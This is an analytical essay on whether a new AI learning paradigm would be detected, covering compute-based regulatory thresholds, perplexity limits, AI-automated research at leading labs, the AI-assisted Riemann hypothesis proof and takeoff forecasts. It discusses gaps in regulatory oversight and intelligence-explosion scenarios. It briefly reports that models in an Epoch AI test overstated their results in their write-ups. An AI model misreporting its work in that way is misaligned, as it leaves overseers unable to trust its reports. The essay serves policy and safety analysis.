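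Later measurements suggest that the transformer's rate of improvement with added computation would have been a better sign than its performance at any one scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage over the older LSTM grew with the amount of computation. A researcher comparing the two in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations would have seen a useful improvement, and further runs of 10¹⁸ operations would have shown the advantage growing. Each of those larger runs would have needed only about a hundred-thousandth of the computation in a run of 10²³ operations. A new method whose lead over transformers kept widening with computation would deserve attention even if its best model was still poor.

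A widening lead could be easy to miss. Yudkowsky suggested that the decisive method might show no large gain on existing tests but improve much faster on tasks that few people had thought to measure. Laboratories may also keep their curves secret. Many ideas that look good in small experiments stop helping in large ones, so a widening lead would also give false alarms.

Much better data efficiency is another possible sign. Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed the original EfficientZero, which reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. Yudkowsky said the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view as applied to modern AI, although he was unsure how much experience the earlier system, MuZero, would have needed. In the five years since, EfficientZero has not led to a general system that learns as quickly as people do. One surprising result in video games is therefore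 weak evidence that a breakthrough is near. The evidence would be much stronger if a single unmodified method produced the same improvement in several unrelated kinds of work.

Learning that continues after training would be the most direct sign of the ability that Patel and others think is missing. A simple test would be to give a system the same job for a month, without retraining it, and compare its work in the first and fourth weeks. If the system kept improving and could use what it had learned in a different job, it would be doing something models with frozen parameters can't.

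A system that keeps learning would also be harder to assess. Developers usually test a model before release and assume that its abilities will stay much the same. Byrnes points out that such a system might fail to understand something during the test and work it out later. Evaluators would therefore have to measure how fast it learned and repeat their tests after release.

All these signs would appear only after somebody had found the new method, so they can't show when that will happen. For scaling, Genewein and colleagues recommend continually updating forecasts with new measurements. For self-improvement, they suggest fitting curves to its early stages. They offer no equivalent for paradigm shifts, which they consider nearly impossible to predict. If Byrnes is right that a method could go from obscure to superhuman in a single training run, there might also be no time to act on the signs.

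### Would rules based on computation notice?

Regulators often have to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what the models can do. The European Union and California use the amount of computation that went into training as a guide.

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

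These thresholds suit LLMs because more computation has usually meant more ability. A new method that needed far less computation would break that connection. If it needed a thousandth as much, then with only 10²³ operations it could match a model trained with 10²⁶. That is a hundredth of the EU threshold and a thousandth of California's. Byrnes estimates that a human-level system would need even less, about 2 × 10²² operations. He expects tens of thousands of groups to be able to afford such training once the method is known. He thinks knowing where all the large data centres are and what runs in them would help governments only slightly.

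The thresholds are most likely to miss a small group. A large company would probably still cross them, because it would have little reason to leave most of its data centre idle. The regulator would then know that a large model existed, but could not tell from the number of operations that it was a new kind of system. Two models trained with 10²⁶ operations would look the same on this measure even if one was a thousand times more efficient.

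The EU has a partial remedy. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act include the model's autonomy and its ability to learn new tasks. The Commission can also change the threshold as algorithms improve. In California, a state agency must recommend updates to the definition each year. But officials can use these powers only on a model they know about. The EU's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before release. If Byrnes is right that superintelligence would arrive during testing, the system might not yet count as a general-purpose model under the Act.

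### Would a limit based on prediction notice?

A limit could instead depend on what a model can do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a laboratory would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they suggest using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

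Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each step the model assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and over *N* tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that alternated between giving the correct token probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 would also have a perplexity of 4.

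This measure would detect some breakthroughs that a computation threshold would miss. If a small group found a far more efficient way to learn from text, its model would have unusually low perplexity even if training took few operations. Regulators would still need to know about the model and test it on text that was not in its training data.

Other breakthroughs would barely change a model's perplexity, which measures how well it predicts text. In a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan of Anthropic gave the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models support his first objection. They improved greatly while the underlying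 model stayed the same, so that model's perplexity would have shown little of their progress.

Perplexity would be an even worse guide to the kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which would not learn by imitating text. Redwood Research found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next token of a text. A digital copy of an outstanding physicist would therefore probably come nowhere near a perplexity limit that laboratories had set for LLMs, even if a million copies worked together at a thousand times the original's speed. A system that did not assign probabilities to words would have no perplexity to measure.

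## Would people or AI systems make the breakthrough?

In Steven Byrnes's scenario, people discover the new learning algorithm. When he described the scenario in 2025, AI did little research on its own. By November 2026, AI was doing much of the research at the leading companies and had helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics, so the next great idea in AI may not come from a person.

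People could find the advance alone, or they could choose the problem and supply the main idea while AI tools write the code, run the experiments and suggest improvements. AI could also find it with little direction, for example if a company told thousands of agents to look for a better way to train models. Few researchers at the leading companies still work without AI, so the main uncertainty is whether AI will remain a tool.

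### How much research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Patel reports a similar rise at OpenAI, where the 10% of researchers who used AI most went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. These figures show how much work AI does, but not whether it has important ideas, and a person could still think of the breakthrough even if AI led many of the routine experiments.

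How fast the models improve is better evidence of what all this work achieves. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computation and staffing. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

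According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many test results have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

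*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain the current acceleration. METR guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of it. On that guess, AI assistance alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

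Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by mid-July. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the review.

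AI could speed up research without having deep ideas. If it writes the code, finds the bugs and watches the training runs, the work goes faster and researchers have more time to think.

### From routine work to new ideas

AI mastered the most routine research first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test that gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly every time fifteen months later.

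Choosing which experiment to run takes more judgement. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) tested this judgement on eight open-ended problems typical of research at leading AI companies. Each model designed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while a separate coding agent carried out the experiments for all the models. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computation on an H100 chip. Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt.

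Claude Opus 5.5 reached the experts' scores with 2.3 times less computation, at about a thirtieth of the cost of a human attempt. If the best expert needed 20 hours on the chip, Opus 5.5 would need a little under nine. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's lead could be small. This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores have not started improving faster in the same way, so the models may be getting much quicker at reaching good results but not much better at reaching excellent ones.

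Sherburn counts picking an interesting problem as part of research taste, but TasteVal leaves it out. The models started from problems people had already chosen.

AI does worse when it has to judge or propose ideas. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's improvement over guessing was a little over a third of a researcher's.

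Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, a brilliant, original proposal would also score badly if no human published it in 2026.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their scores are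 weak evidence about whether they could have invented it.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that people had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the result fits Epoch AI's finding that AI can carry out a research project from start to finish yet produce nothing as good as what people found.

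All this suggests that, as of mid-2026, a major discovery in AI was more likely to come from people using AI tools than from AI working with little direction. But the models are improving quickly, and in mathematics they have since come up with some remarkable ideas.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis?

Byrnes gives the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem that might still be unsolved for lack of an insight. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some that mathematicians already understood. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. AI made several advances on the problem in 2026, with different amounts of human direction.

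Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member told an unreleased version of Claude, with little direction, to make a serious attempt at the problem. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question by raising the share of the zeros proven to be on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

In October, an AI system proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. It says roughly that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could be. Human experts have worked through the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

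Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. The best record of who did what is Alpöge's statement, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

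According to the statement, Alpöge set the direction. He wanted to combine two very different ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to a corresponding situation in number theory. Claude increasingly took the lead from then on, and Alpöge wrote that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

His example builds on a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers. A polynomial of degree 300 has at most 300 zeros, counting a zero that repeats ten times as ten. So if every solution to a problem is a tenfold zero of such a polynomial, the problem has at most 30 solutions. Mathematicians find repeated zeros by differentiating, but there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

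Alpöge and Claude explored whether a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, could replace a repeated zero, with each lift acting like one repetition. Claude suggested that studying the primes up to *X* would take √*X* lifts, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish mathematicians, and he says there were tens of such moments.

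The proof therefore falls between people using AI tools and AI working with little direction. A person chose the problem and the approach, but Claude supplied ideas that astonished a specialist, which tools don't usually do. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report by Quanta's Konstantin Kakaes that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's mostly single-prompt results in October.

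That guidance may explain why Claude succeeded in November after failing in August, but other things had also changed. Alpöge's timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, in a release that its own model had produced. AI may therefore have supplied part of the starting point too.

People might also have found a proof without AI. Alessandro Masullo has written a 940-page draft that way, but he says it is far from ready. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours of its release.

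The case shows that AI can contribute deep ideas to a problem that resisted people for more than 160 years. It also shows how badly experts can misjudge when this will happen. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the site Metaculus was still about 2035. These misses give some reason to doubt confident predictions that AI will not soon contribute deep ideas to AI research.

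### What the proof leaves open about AI research

Everyone working on the Riemann hypothesis knew exactly what they had to prove, but nobody can say as exactly what learning algorithm general AI lacks, and no program can certify such an algorithm in a day. Claude also didn't have to decide that the Riemann hypothesis was worth proving.

Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless thinks the proof is a serious warning. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. Williams, by contrast, considers the possibility that the skill won't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, in which case AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

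Patel argues that AI is better suited to AI research than to mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and inventing a new field can matter more to them than settling a conjecture. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method trains models more efficiently or makes them smarter. They can measure that without a theory, and Patel says deep learning has needed little new theory so far.

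Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because many had already seen that attention, its central mechanism, could help networks handle long sequences and train in parallel. If the greatest recent advance in AI came largely from connecting existing ideas, an AI system that knows the whole literature and never gets tired might be good at finding the next one.

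The transformer's advantage also showed up in very small experiments, so an AI system trying thousands of combinations would probably have noticed it. But an idea that shows no benefit until it is nearly complete, as Byrnes expects of the brain's algorithm, may be much harder to find this way. Without improving test scores to guide it, the system would need to judge which unproven ideas are worth pursuing, and models are still worse at this than people.

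Epoch AI's result is a problem for Patel even in the easier case. The models in that test had a measurable goal and money for experiments, and were looking for a method within human reach, but they achieved only a small part of its gain. He could reply that mathematicians had similar reasons for doubt a year ago, and that a 15% success can become a complete one within a few generations of models.

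### How long would people need alone?

In 2025, the AI Futures Project published a takeoff forecast alongside its *AI 2027* scenario. The forecast estimates how long humans alone would need to get from one advanced kind of AI to the next, then divides these times by how much AI would speed up the research.

The starting point is a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of an AI company's best programmers, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the same for all of AI research. A superintelligent AI researcher is far better than any person at AI research, and a superintelligence is far better than any person at every mental task.

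| Stage | Years with humans alone | Speed of research at the start of the stage, compared with humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 times |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 times |

These are central estimates, and the forecast also gives a 15% chance that the first stage takes no time. Together the stages would take humans about 118 years. With AI's help, they would take less than two years even if research sped up only at the end of each stage (4/5 + 19/25 + 95/250 = 1.94). In the scenario they take about nine months.

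If these numbers are roughly right, people are unlikely to take AI from human level to superintelligence by ordinary research before AI takes over the research. METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up, which would shorten 118 years only to about 69, so the forecast depends on AI becoming a far better researcher than it is now.

Byrnes thinks people could make the same progress with at most 30 person-years of work once they had the right algorithm. The two estimates differ so much because the forecast assumes a long series of further improvements, while Byrnes assumes that one discovery would make most of them unnecessary. No one has done this yet, so neither estimate is based on a real example.

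### Will automated research take over?

Patel expects automated research to lead. Earlier in 2026, he would probably have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, possibly as early as 2027.

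His forecast depends on the speed-up compounding. Suppose the speed of research doubles each time it makes as much progress as used to take two years. After the first doubling, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and the next three. All the doublings after the first take less than two years in total, however many there are. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. But METR has measured only about one doubling, and a shortage of computation or good ideas could stop the acceleration early.

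Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, gave a reason to doubt such a loop in *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014). He pointed out that Intel already used tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then helped to design the next ones. Chips kept improving enormously, but each doubling took about the same time. The work seems to have become harder about as fast as the designers became more capable.

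Intel's experience shows that a feedback loop does not always lead to accelerating progress. But better chips did not make Intel's engineers cleverer, and the company could not make copies of its engineers. If AI systems do the research themselves, the researchers can become both more capable and more numerous. METR's finding also suggests that AI development has recently sped up, whereas chips improved at a steady pace. It is too early to know which pattern AI will follow.

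Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, doubts the loop for different reasons. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They also expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do.

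This gap fits the evidence from 2026 well. AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis and choose experiments efficiently, but it was poor at judging proposals, and its open-ended research disappointed the experts. The argument about organisations is less relevant here, because a laboratory could discover a new learning algorithm long before other organisations learned to use it.

Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that developers should build AI that is good at doing research with people, from choosing problems to analysing results. They point out that earlier paradigm shifts usually combined a new method with new data. For example, the image-recognition network AlexNet needed the ImageNet collection of photographs, and reasoning models needed problems with checkable answers. Each advance took people much effort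 and many failed attempts. Because humans and AI are good at different things, Weston and Foerster expect a partnership to find the missing paradigm shifts sooner and more safely than AI alone would.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis looks like a success for this approach, since Alpöge chose a promising direction and Claude developed it further than he could. But it also suggests that the partnership may not stay balanced for long. Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more ways. Once human partners mostly slow the work down, a company in a race will be tempted to remove them, even if that is less safe.

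Byrnes replies that the effects of a new paradigm matter more than who finds it. If LLMs discovered the brain's learning algorithm, the resulting system would still learn differently from LLMs, and it would be as powerful and as hard to make safe as if people had discovered it. People who expect LLMs to automate AI research therefore can't ignore the next paradigm, because the automated researchers may produce it.

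Byrnes is right about what the algorithm could do, but whether people or AI systems discovered it would affect when it arrived and what else existed by then. He guesses that his paradigm is 5 to 25 years away. If that assumes research at human speed, doubling the speed would shorten the wait to between 2½ and 12½ years. An AI system that could make such a discovery with little direction would already be an extraordinary scientist. The new system might be far better still, but it would therefore not be the first to surpass humans at research.
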